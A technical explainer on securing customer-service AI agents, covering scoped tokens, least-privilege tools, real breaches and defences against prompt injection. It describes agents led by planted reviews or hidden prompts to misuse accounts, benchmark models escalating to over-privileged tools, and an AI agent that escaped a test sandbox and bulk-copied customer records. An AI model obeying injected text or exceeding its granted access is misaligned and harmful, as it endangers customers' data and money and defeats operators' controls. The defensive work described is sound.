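OAuth is a standard for giving a program limited access to someone's account without the password. The access comes as a token, a string that the receiving service can verify. An extension called token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another with narrower permissions. The program can present a subject token, for the party whose authority it wants to use, together with an actor token, for the party that will act. The shop's lookup would work like this:

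1. The customer logs in, and the shop's login server issues a token for customer 7730. The software keeps this token out of the model's context.
2. When the model generates an order lookup, the software sends the login server the customer's token as the subject and the agent's own token as the actor. It requests permission to read orders and nothing else.
3. The login server verifies both tokens and confirms that the shop allows this agent to act for customers. It returns a new token that names customer 7730 as the subject and the agent as the actor. This token works only at the order API and expires in five minutes.
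4. The order API verifies the token, looks up who owns the order, and compares the owner with the subject.

The software could instead pass on the customer's own login token. The API would then treat the agent as the customer, who can also change the password and close the account. RFC 8693 calls such an arrangement impersonation. Under delegation, the agent keeps a separate identity, and the shop can restrict it separately:

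allowed calls = (what the customer may do) ∩ (what the agent may do) ∩ (what the token permits)

The symbol ∩ means that a call must appear in all three sets. Customers may close their own accounts, but an agent without permission to close accounts cannot close them on a customer's behalf. The log also records which agent acted for which customer.

The permissions in a token, called scopes, are often coarse. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope for reading files does not specify which files, for what purpose or how many times. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can add details such as one order number and a maximum refund of $80, but the API's developers must write code to enforce them.

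Short lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. Suppose 1,200 customers an hour open a chat, and the software obtains one five-minute token for each. About 1,200 × 5/60 = 100 tokens are valid at any moment. A thief who copies those tokens can read 100 customers' orders for a few minutes, while the service key would give access to the records of all 2 million customers. But an intruder who stays for a day could collect tokens for up to 28,800 customers. Short lifetimes also achieve little if the software stores longer-lived credentials, such as customers' login tokens or the refresh tokens used to obtain new ones.

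The database can also enforce the same limit through row-level rules. It adds a condition to every query, so a request for all orders returns only the current customer's. If a developer forgets the check in a new tool, a query for another customer's order still returns nothing.

Developers can easily undermine row-level rules by accident. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a table's owner and the database's superusers bypass the rules by default, so the agent's software needs an ordinary login. Programs also reuse database connections, and if the software doesn't update the customer number, it may give one customer the previous customer's records. Developers often pass the customer number in a setting that any query on the connection can change. This is acceptable when developers have written all the queries, but a chatbot that writes its own, like the one Black Lantern Security tested,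 could change the setting and then read any row.

The main obstacle is that many internal APIs were designed for staff and cannot accept a customer's token. The shop can put a small gateway in front of the order API instead of rewriting it. The gateway accepts customer tokens, checks who owns the order, and holds the service key. The key still grants full access, but it has moved from the software that runs the conversation to a program that receives only order numbers and tokens.

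### Seven requirements for agent authorization

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on authorization for tool-using agents in their September 2026 survey. They sort the parties to a call into five layers: the human user, the company that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools and services that carry out the request. Authority starts with the user and should only narrow as it passes down the layers. The shop has no sub-agents, so its chain runs from the customer through the shop and the agent to the order API. In this scheme, a tool or service that the agent needs permission to use, such as an inbox it reads, can also be a route for indirect injection.

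The survey proposes seven requirements, which the table applies to the shop:

| Requirement | What it means for the shop | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Each call is traceable to a customer | A record of the parties that holds across several companies |
| Explicit delegation | The token lists what the agent may do for the customer | A shared vocabulary for describing tasks |
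| Narrowing at each step | A sub-agent that looks up orders cannot issue refunds | A way for another company to verify the narrowing |
| Limits on combined information | Permitted lookups cannot add up to a customer list | Any mechanism that ties such a limit to the task |
| Limits in time | The agent's authority ends when the request is complete | Credentials that follow the task as well as the clock |
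| Enforcement at each call | Code outside the model can refuse the call | A standard place for that code |
| Tamper-resistant records | An attacker who controls the agent cannot rewrite the log | A way to match records between companies |

Surapani and colleagues consider enforcing rules and limiting combined information the main unsolved problems. Several research systems already enforce rules at each call, so enforcement mainly needs standardization. Limiting combined information is harder, and none of the ten families of mechanisms the researchers examined earned more than a partial rating for it.

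The survey also explains why the token has to identify the customer. A check close to the model can take the conversation into account, but a call that takes another path may avoid it. A check in the API covers every call that arrives there, but it usually has only the token to go by.

Common platforms don't supply such a credential. Surapani and colleagues write that every call on Amazon Bedrock Agents can be traced to the agent's service role, but the credential doesn't identify the person the agent is acting for. They describe the same pattern at Google and Microsoft. A shop that builds on one of these platforms therefore has to pass on the customer's identity itself. These judgments are based on documentation, not tests of running systems, but they are consistent with an industry survey the paper cites, in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person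 across all their systems.

For a single company with one agent and a fixed set of tools, Surapani and colleagues call attribution and enforcement essential, audit records important, and the other requirements less urgent. That seems right for the shop if each session can open only one customer's records, since there is little to combine. With the shared service account, limits on combined information become urgent, because an attacker could copy the whole customer list through a few hundred chats full of permitted searches.

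### Standards for agent identity

The shop can build its lookup on finished standards, because the IETF has published both token exchange and Rich Authorization Requests. OAuth 2.1, which consolidates the OAuth standard, was still a draft when Surapani and colleagues checked on 16 August 2026, and its working group planned to submit it for final review in December. Standards written specifically for agents are less advanced. The IETF draft that covers the largest part of the problem, AI Agent Authentication and Authorization, was at that time an individual submission that no working group had adopted. It treats an agent as a program with delegated authority and calls for preserving the user's identity throughout.

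The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting agents to tools, bases its authorization rules on OAuth 2.1. Its revision of 28 July 2026 requires the agent's software to specify which server each token is for, limiting the token's use elsewhere. It also defines a step-up process, in which the software starts with narrow permissions and requests more when a server rejects a call for insufficient permissions. But the rules cover only the connection between the agent's software and the tool server, so a company can follow them fully and still have a tool server that queries the order database with one shared login.

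NIST is still collecting views on agent identity. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. NIST (2026) set 2 April as the deadline for comments, and the paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a notice for a November conference session. NIST now offers a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites more on a rolling basis.

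### When the platform is the weak point

Many companies rent their chat agent from a supplier that stores credentials for all its client companies' systems. An intruder who breaks into the supplier can use those credentials to access the systems directly, without going through the chat.

This happened in 2025 to Drift, a website chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the security firm that investigated:

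1. Between March and June 2025, the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, and downloaded material from several of its projects.
2. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and obtained the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems.
3. With those tokens, the intruder read the customers' data.

CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub or why the tokens were in that cloud environment. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from companies' Salesforce databases to 8–18 August. The intruder searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other systems.

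One victim, the internet company Cloudflare, had used Drift to let any visitor to its website contact the company. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the intruder first logged in to the company's Salesforce system on 12 August with the chat agent's credential. Over the next few days the intruder counted the records and studied how they were organized, then on 17 August copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had pasted secrets into some of these cases, and Cloudflare found and replaced 104 of its own API tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August.

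The credential behind a public chat window gave read access to the company's support cases, so stealing it was enough to get them, without misleading a model. A chatbot that only takes down questions needs permission to create a case but not to read other cases.

The same intruder also used tokens for Drift Email, which had much narrower access. Larsen and colleagues report that these tokens could open only mailboxes that someone had connected to Drift, not others at the same company. The intruder used them on a very small number of accounts, possibly because few people had connected a mailbox, but the restriction protected the mailboxes that weren't connected.

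Restricting the tokens to known IP addresses would also have helped. Salesloft published the addresses that genuine Drift traffic comes from. If the Salesforce systems had accepted the tokens only from those addresses, the intruder would have had to send requests through Drift's own servers. Cloudflare recommends this restriction for outside applications, along with least privilege.

In ServiceNow's BodySnatcher flaw, by contrast, the agent did act with an individual user's authority, but a stranger could choose the user. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found the flaw in the interface that outside chatbots use to reach ServiceNow's agents. AppOmni traces it to two mistakes. ServiceNow had given every customer the same secret for authenticating these chatbots, and the platform let anyone with that secret link a conversation to a user's account by supplying the user's email address,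 without a password or second factor.

In his demonstration, Costello posed as an administrator and had one of the product's built-in AI agents create a new administrator account. The agent's settings required confirmation before each change. He couldn't see the request, but he waited a few seconds and sent his approval through the same channel. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and within a week ServiceNow had replaced the secret and removed the agent.

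AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow, calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. TechInformed notes that the official vulnerability record describes it more conservatively, as impersonating a user and acting with whatever permissions that user has. The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because the impersonated user can be an administrator. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, a database entry for the flaw, classifies it as execution with unnecessary privileges. Still, a permission check on each call would not have stopped the demonstration, since administrators are allowed to create accounts. Passing on a user's identity limits the damage only if the platform has verified that identity.

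Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes a flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building customer-service agents. A company could restrict a developer to editing a single agent, but Google ran the custom code of all the agents in a project in one shared environment. Someone who could edit one agent could therefore replace the program that ran the code for all of them. They could then read customers' conversations with the other agents and insert false messages, such as a request to re-enter a password.

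The attacker needed permission to edit an agent, so the danger came from dishonest employees and stolen developer accounts, not from outsiders using the chat. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June. Google said it knew of no compromised customers, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* (2025) describes an earlier flaw that let a person with access to an agent take over its service account and use that account's permissions.

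Customer-specific tokens would have been only a partial defence against an attack like the one Varonis describes. An intruder in the shared environment could have copied tokens that passed through it, but these would have opened only the records of customers who were chatting at the time. The conversations would still have leaked, and a customer who typed a password in response to a false message would have given the intruder a new login.

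### People without a login

Customer-specific credentials depend on a verified login, and many people who contact a shop don't have one. The shop can vary what its agent may open according to the evidence:

| Evidence of identity | What the agent can open or do |
|---|---|
| None | Opening hours, returns policy, product information |
| A private link from an order confirmation | The delivery status of that order |
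| A phone number or email address that matches an account | Nothing private until the person passes a further check |
| A login | The customer's own orders, and refunds within the cap |
| A login and a new code sent to an existing contact | Changes to the account's email address |

Shops often let guests look up an order with its number and a postcode. A former partner may know the postcode, and a script can try every five-digit order number. A long random link in the confirmation email is harder to guess, and it carries its own permission, like the ticket Hardy proposed for the compiler. Anyone who is forwarded the email gets the same permission, so the link should expire soon after delivery and should never give access to the refund tool.

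A phone agent can see the caller's number, but callers can forge it. Email addresses are also weak evidence of identity, as the attacks with mismatched senders showed. The software can use either one to find the account the person claims to own, then send a passcode to a contact already on that account. Ordinary code should check the passcode the person enters and request a customer token only if it matches, because if the model makes that decision, the caller can try to manipulate the model.

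AppOmni likewise recommends a second factor whenever a platform links an outside identity to an account. It prefers authenticator apps to text messages, which an attacker can receive by taking over the victim's phone number. It also warns that changing the account-linking setting in ServiceNow is not enough, because the script that links the accounts must also perform the check.

Some honest callers will still fail verification, such as a woman who phones about her father's parcel and has no access to his codes. The shop can let the father authorize her in advance, with a token that names him as the subject and her as the actor, or have an employee handle the call.

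### When the login is genuine but the request isn't

*AI Agents Security*, a blog post that uses an online shop as its example, recommends treating the agent as an outsider with the same access as the customer. On this view, a customer gains nothing by tricking the agent, because it can do no damage "that the user cannot also cause on their own".

Readers objected in the comments that an agent can do damage the customer would never choose to do. One described a useful-looking prompt, shared online, with hidden instructions to buy gift cards and send them to a stranger. Another worried that a customer might ask for drills that no reviewer has criticized for overheating, and a planted review could influence what the agent does with the cart or account later in the session. In both cases, the customer's login is genuine and covers the action, so every authorization check passes.

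The blogger distinguishes a risk to the user from a risk to the system. If a swindler persuades a grandmother to buy gift cards, she loses money, but the bank's other customers are safe. If he can fool a bank teller in the same way, every customer's account is at risk. This is a good reason to prefer customer-specific credentials, but the comparison understates the danger of planted text. If 3,000 logged-in customers ask about a product with a planted review, and the text works on the agent in one conversation in 20, the agent misuses 150 accounts. The shop can't treat this as each customer's own problem, because it gave its agent the review.

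Narrow tokens reduce this risk too. The software can answer product questions with a token that gives access only to the catalogue, and obtain another for payments or account changes after the customer confirms on a page that the model does not control. Surapani and colleagues similarly suggest allowing low-risk reads with a narrow token and a log entry, while requiring the owner's renewed approval for payments, outgoing messages and permission changes.

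They also warn that people who receive too many confirmation requests start to approve them mechanically. A bare request to allow an action gives the customer little to judge. The shop should require confirmation only for consequential actions and show the amount, the recipient and the text that prompted the request. With those details, a customer who asked about drills will probably notice a request to send a gift card to a stranger.

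## Cutting down tools, fields and volume

A token for one customer keeps the agent out of other customers' records. But the agent can still read more about that customer than the question requires, and it has tools it doesn't use in most conversations. The gateway that accepts such tokens may also take months to build, and until then the shared service account can open everything. With or without the gateway, the shop can reduce what the agent can request. OpenAI's security principles for companies that deploy agents call this "Constrain authority to the task at hand".

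The shop can apply least privilege at five levels:

| Level | What the shop decides | Example of too much access |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the model can see at all | A discount-code tool left over from development |
| Steps | Whether the agent may use a tool at this point | A refund tool in a chat about opening hours |
| Values | What a call may contain | An email to any address the model fills in |
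| Fields | Which parts of a record come back | The fraud score |
| Volume | How many records the agent can read in total | 5,000 customers in one chat |

### Rebuilding the shop's agent

Suppose the shop started with the quickest design, a single tool that runs any database query the model writes, as in the chatbot Black Lantern Security tested. One call can return the whole customer table, so the read-access formula, min(*N*, *c* × *r*), gives all 2 million records per session.

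The developers first replace the query tool with the customer search, which lowers the limit to 5,000 records. They then replace the search with a purpose-built endpoint, an address in the API that handles only one kind of question. The endpoint for "Where is my parcel?" takes an order number and a postcode and returns one order or nothing, so the 50 calls in a session can expose at most 50 records.

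Purpose-built endpoints also restrict the values in a call. The shop can replace the email tool, which accepts any address and any text, with one that sends a return label to the address already on the order. The model fills in only the order number. A planted review might still get the agent to send a label nobody asked for, but the agent could not use this tool to send customer data to a stranger.

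To count fields as well as records, multiply by *f*, the number of fields that come back with each record:

values exposed ≤ min(*N*, *c* × *r*) × *f*

Suppose the order API returns 40 fields, but a question about a parcel needs only the status, the courier and the expected date. The endpoint should have a list of permitted fields and send only those to the agent's software. If it used a list of forbidden fields instead, any field added later would go into the chat by default.

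Finally, the developers allow three lookups per session. The table counts each order as one customer's record.

| Version | Rows per call | Calls per session | Fields per record | Most records per session | Most values per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any database query | 2,000,000 | 50 | 40 | 2,000,000 | 80,000,000 |
| Customer search | 100 | 50 | 40 | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| One order per call | 1 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 2,000 |
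| Three fields per order | 1 | 50 | 3 | 50 | 150 |
| Three lookups per session | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Returning fewer fields helps even when the token only gives access to one customer's data, because an impostor with a stolen password then sees three values from that customer's record instead of 40.

The table has no row for showing the agent tools only when needed, because doing so doesn't change the worst case when the customer is hostile. The software can withhold the refund tool until it finds an order that qualifies, but a hostile customer can make the tool available by asking about such an order. Withholding tools helps when the customer is honest and the attacker's text is in a product review. If the customer is asking about drills, the agent has no refund tool that the text could lead it to misuse.

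The rebuilt agent answers fewer questions. The query tool could have found the parcel that a customer sent to her sister last spring, but the new endpoint needs an order number. A customer with four parcels also reaches the session limit. Both customers have to wait for an employee, so the shop should check how often this happens before it finalizes the limits.

### Models with a choice of tools

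A shop might keep the query tool as a fallback and trust the model to use the narrow endpoint whenever that is enough. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether models do this. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios in eight areas, including business, healthcare and databases. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, three with narrow privileges and three with broader ones. Any of the six can complete the task alone, so the agent never needs a broader tool.

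The first call to each narrow tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call succeeds. The researchers counted how often an agent used a broader tool within five turns, before it had tried all three narrow ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and under 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

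Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably fix the problem. One small model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7% after this training, while its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Models may choose badly because nobody has told them how much privilege each tool carries. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models under five conditions:

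- no guidance;
- a label on each tool with its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10;
- an instruction to use the minimum permissions and, after an error, to retry at the same level first;
- the labels and the instruction together;
- an irrelevant label in the same format, giving the tool's typical response time.

They also noticed that the benchmark's measure misses many escalations. It doesn't count cases where the agent switches to a broader tool after each narrow one has failed once, even though a retry would have worked. Without guidance, Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on that measure but used a broader tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. The next table gives this fuller count for the five larger models.

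| Model | Used a broader tool: no guidance | Labels | Instruction | Both | Finished without one: no guidance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

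On the benchmark's own measure, the labels helped every model with much room to improve, by up to 19.3 percentage points, and the response times helped none. But on most models the labels mainly delayed escalation. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B without guidance tried one narrow tool and then escalated. With labels, it tried all three before escalating. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool successfully.

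Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rates in most columns, partly because it usually stopped after the errors and reported the failure. Without guidance, it finished only 19.9% of the tasks by any means. Stopping is safe, but a customer whose order lookup failed once would expect the agent to try again.

These models are not the newest (the team used a later one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to draft the labels), and real tools don't fail on every first call. When nothing failed, the two Qwen models that the team ran on its own computer used a broader tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. The high rates therefore apply to cases where a tool fails. The shop's order service will sometimes fail, though, and the agent would then turn to the fallback.

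Training models to choose narrow tools works better than training them on refusals. Yang and colleagues showed small Qwen models examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning to reward finishing tasks with narrow tools and penalize early escalation. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged tool use fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and it kept at least 99% of its scores on three general tests. But the training and the test both used a pattern of one failure followed by a success, so the model may have learned to retry more than to compare privileges. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) proposes a related method that penalizes only the authority a task does not need.

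A shop that removes the query tool doesn't have to rely on the model to avoid calling it. Parkinson and colleagues likewise recommend labels as an easy addition to enforcement, not a replacement for it.

### Limits set outside the model

Developers can decide by hand which of five tools to remove, but a company with 160 needs a way to find out which ones each task requires. Records of past calls are a poor guide. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find a failed software release in a set of logs and file a bug report. The agent used a command-line terminal in 31% of runs, but removing the terminal made no measurable difference because the agent could read copies of the logs another way. Removing the file-reading tool cut the success rate from 93% to 5%.

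They define a tool's necessity for a task as the difference that removing it makes:

necessity = Pr(success with the tool) − Pr(success without the tool)

This gives 0.93 − 0.05 = 0.88 for the file reader and about zero for the terminal. PRISM applies the idea in four steps:

1. It runs tasks in a sandbox, a copy of the environment that it can reset, with different tools missing each time.
2. It trains a model on the results to predict which other combinations would still work.
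3. It groups similar tasks into roles and gives each role a small set of tools, chosen to leave an attacker few high-risk ones.
4. At the start of a session, another model reads the task description and assigns a role. If it is unsure, PRISM grants only the tools that the two likeliest roles share and asks the user to confirm the rest.

In tests on 325 tasks with 160 tools, PRISM cut the average number of available tools from 45.7 to 9.9. The share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach from one compromised tool fell from 100% to 15.9%. Agents completed 78.2% of tasks, compared with 79.4% when they had every tool, a difference that could be due to chance. PRISM also prompted for confirmation in 6.8% of sessions.

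The agents took at least one high-risk action in 6.1% of 486 cases with planted instructions, compared with 58.2% when they had full access. The environments were simulated and the underlying models date from 2024. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a role can also block legitimate work when customers bring new kinds of task.

The shop could run the same experiment without the prediction model. Five tools have only 32 possible combinations, so replaying 200 test conversations with each would take 6,400 runs.

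*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read the user's request and write rules for which tools the agent may call and with which values. If a customer asks about order 48213, the rules might permit a lookup of that number and nothing else. Ordinary code checks every call against the rules. As the agent gathers information, the language model can propose new rules, and a logic solver determines whether they would permit any call that the old ones blocked. Progent applies stricter rules automatically but needs approval for looser ones.

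On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. To imitate a careless user, the test automatically approved every change that loosened Progent's rules. When people reviewed the rules, the rate fell to zero. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, and that hostile text in a tool result may cause the update step to relax them.

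A comparison in the PRISM paper supports the first objection. For this test, the researchers wrote Progent's rules themselves, with one template for each class of task. The agents took a high-risk action in 20.5% of the injection cases and completed 76.3% of tasks. The two tests used different models and counted attacks differently, so the gap between 1.0% and 20.5% doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the rules, but the result clearly depends a good deal on who writes them and how.

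Approval is also harder to arrange in a public chat, where the person asking may be the attacker. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of rule updates needed approval. If the shop has 4,000 chats a day with five updates each, an employee would have to approve 1,200 updates, which would take 20 hours a day at one minute each. Refusing every update that loosens the rules would save that time but leave some customers without help.

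*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into low-risk and high-risk ones, then decides at each step which of them the agent can use. When the agent proposes only low-risk calls, it keeps all the low-risk tools. When it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets just the tools it named, and a second language model checks each call against a summary of the task so far. If it proposes both kinds at once, the high-risk calls wait for a later step.

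On AgentDojo, AgenTRIM had the lowest attack success rate among the benchmark's standard defences and completed more tasks than the unprotected agent. However, it took about 1.85 times as long to respond and cost about twice as much to run. The summary also draws on tool results, so text planted in them could influence the judge.

OAuth grants permission for a kind of operation, such as issuing refunds. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, which would instead authorize the specific task the user described, such as refunding the broken lamp in one particular order. PAuth also treats the agent as untrusted. *Beyond OAuth* argues that permissions can be precise even though ordinary language is ambiguous, but a customer who writes "please sort this out" has not specified a refund, a replacement or an amount.

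*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by having people list the permitted actions and resources for each task in advance. The model cannot add to the list, and the service checks each call before running it. This suits a shop, which handles the same few tasks every day.

Whichever system selects the tools, the software has to reject calls to any other tool. Leaving a tool out of the descriptions that the model sees is not enough. In the test by Parkinson and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B called tools that did not exist in 96 of 544 scenarios, even without any guidance. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) enforces the limit in the operating system. It runs the agent in a closed compartment with a separate channel for each function the task needs, so the agent cannot send a request to any other function. However, the experiment used the benchmark's own solutions to choose the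 functions, and a company would not have such solutions.

The good results for PRISM, Progent and AgenTRIM apply only partly to the shop, because the tests mostly treated reading as safe. AgenTRIM labels read-only tools low-risk by default, so they stay available. In its AgentDojo test, Progent allowed non-sensitive read-only tools throughout. In two of its three benchmarks, PRISM left read tools out of the high-risk group. An agent could therefore do well on any of these tests and still have a customer search that exposes 5,000 records in a session. According to the AgenTRIM paper, companies can change the labels. The shop should label its customer search high-risk.

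The tests also assumed an honest user and put the attack in something the agent read, but in the shop the customer may be the attacker. If the system grants whatever access a request requires, a stranger who asks for a refund gives the agent access to the refund tool. Such systems can protect an honest customer from an attack planted in a review, but to guard against a malicious customer, the shop needs rules that apply whatever anyone asks for. Progent supports fixed rules like these, which take priority over those the language model writes. The shop could use them to base access on the customer's login instead of the request.

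### When every call is allowed

The shop now allows three lookups per session, and each lookup follows the rules. A stranger with enough sessions can still build up a copy of the order database. For *S* sessions in a day, the limit becomes:

records exposed in a day ≤ min(*N*, *S* × *c* × *r*, *D*)

Here *D* is a shop-wide daily cap on lookups. Without it, a script would need about 667,000 sessions to read one record for each of the 2 million customers. Suppose honest customers make 6,000 lookups a day and the shop sets *D* at 9,000. An attacker who uses only the spare 3,000 would need 667 days to read them all. But, as with the refund cap, an attacker who opens enough chats can shut honest customers out. Lowering *D* slows data theft but makes it easier to block honest customers.

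Capping each person would be better, but the shop doesn't know which users are separate people. It can count by account, device or network address, but an attacker can have many of each, and hundreds of honest customers may share one office network. Guests have no account to count by. The count also has to cover every route to the records, because a limit in the chat doesn't restrict access through the phone line or the mobile app.

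People can also combine information in ways that a count of records doesn't capture. If order numbers run in sequence, a competitor who places one order each morning can estimate the shop's daily sales without opening anyone else's record. Surapani and colleagues call for limits on combined information, but these are hard to set because authorization checks normally evaluate each call separately, and no single call here is wrong.

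Failed lookups are easier to limit. An honest customer may mistype an order number once or twice, but a script that guesses combinations of order number and postcode fails nearly every time. The shop can block lookups from an address after five failures and raise an alarm when total failures exceed their usual level. These measures do not stop an attacker with a stolen list of correct combinations.

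### Bulk reading at WorkOS

In October 2026, an outside AI agent took customer data from WorkOS, which sells login and access-control software, by sending requests directly to an internal tool's API. No support bot was involved, but the case is relevant here because an unusually high volume of reads revealed the agent, and because the company noticed so late.

WorkOS's sales and customer-facing staff used the tool to look up accounts. According to WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), it gave access to contact details, account histories, summaries of sales calls and support discussions, and information about how customers used the company's products. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) describes what happened:

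1. The API was open to the internet by mistake, and it accepted a predictable credential that developers had meant only for their own computers.
2. On 25 October, the agent gained access for the first time.
3. On 30 October, it retrieved records in bulk. The API had no limit on the rate of requests.
4. After the bulk retrieval had ended, an employee noticed unusually high use of one of the connected systems. WorkOS traced the customer-record queries to the tool and removed it from the internet the same day.

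A security researcher then came forward and said the agent had escaped from a test environment. An outside forensics firm confirmed the link using the researcher's evidence and WorkOS's logs. The researcher told WorkOS that they had deleted the data without sharing it. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) notes that the company has not published how many customers were affected and that nobody has explained how the agent got out.

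The bulk copying was visible in the volume of requests, but the first five days of access were not, presumably because a few early requests did not stand out. The high volume also showed up in a system behind the tool, not in the tool itself, so the shop should count reads at the order database, which receives requests from the agent, the staff screens and any forgotten tool. Bot Mutiny reports that WorkOS is now adding alerts for unusual access patterns and has blocked internet access to all its internally developed tools.

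Even with an alert, an attacker keeps whatever they copy before somebody responds. With the shop's original customer search, a script making ten calls a second at 100 rows each would read 2 million records in about 33 minutes. An employee who checks the totals every morning would find out hours afterwards. With one record per call, the same script would need more than two days, so the employee would catch it partway through. If the shop-wide cap were also in place, the API would stop after 9,000 lookups, even if nobody was watching.

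## Keeping untrusted text away from privileged calls

Limits on tools, fields and volume cap what an attacker can take, but a planted review can still steer the agent's calls within those limits. The shop can also have a separate model with no tools read outsiders' text, and keep that text from ever reaching the model that chooses the calls. Outsiders may still fool the model that reads their text, but it can't make any calls.

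### What makes an agent dangerous

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions for data theft through an agent: access to private data, exposure to content that outsiders can write, and a way to send information out. ForcedLeak met all three, because Agentforce could open the lead records, read text from a public form and request an image from an outside server. Removing any one of them would have stopped the theft. Willison observes that vendors usually block the outbound route, as Salesforce did. He distrusts filters that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers that rate a failing grade in web security.

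An agent that issues refunds can do damage without sending any data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the last condition. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

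A task that needs all three requires human approval or another reliable check.

The shop's original agent has all three properties. Removing the refund and email tools would not change that, because the chat reply goes to whoever is asking. If the software ties each session to the logged-in customer, a customer who tricks the agent gets only their own data, and the remaining danger comes from text that other people wrote. Meta seems to think of the rule this way too, since in its example of a public travel assistant, the untrustworthy input is the web pages the assistant reads, not the user's messages.

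The shop could satisfy the rule by dividing the work:

| Session | Other people's text | Private data | Changes or outside messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | Reviews, delivery notes | Yes | Yes |
| Product questions | Reviews | No | No |
| A customer's own order | None, only fixed fields such as status and date | Yes | Yes |
| Support tickets, for staff | Ticket text | Yes | Only after an employee approves |

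When a customer moves from a product question to an order, the software has to start a fresh context, or the review text will carry over. Some requests need both sessions, for instance when a customer wants a refund only if other buyers report that the same drill overheats.

Meta's later account-recovery tool appears to have had all three properties, and according to the company, its check on the email address failed. Designers can use the rule to see where they need a check, but they still have to build and test it.

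### Separating reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns that give up some flexibility to achieve this, at least in part:

| Pattern | How the shop could use it | What an attacker's text can still do |
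|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu and never sees the results | Text in the results has no effect on the model |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its calls before it reads anything | Change the values inside the planned calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model answers yes or no about each review, and ordinary code counts the answers | Change the answer for one review |
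| Dual LLM | One model reads and has no tools, while another has tools and never reads untrusted text | Change the text that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program before any data arrives | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software deletes the customer's message before the model writes the answer | Influence the choice of lookup, but not the wording of the answer |

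With a fixed menu, the model only matches the customer's message to a menu item. For "my lamp never came", it picks the item that shows the delivery status of the customer's last order, and the software sends the result straight to the customer. The model can't explain the result or decide what to do next, so a customer whose parcel has sat at a depot for nine days has to make another request.

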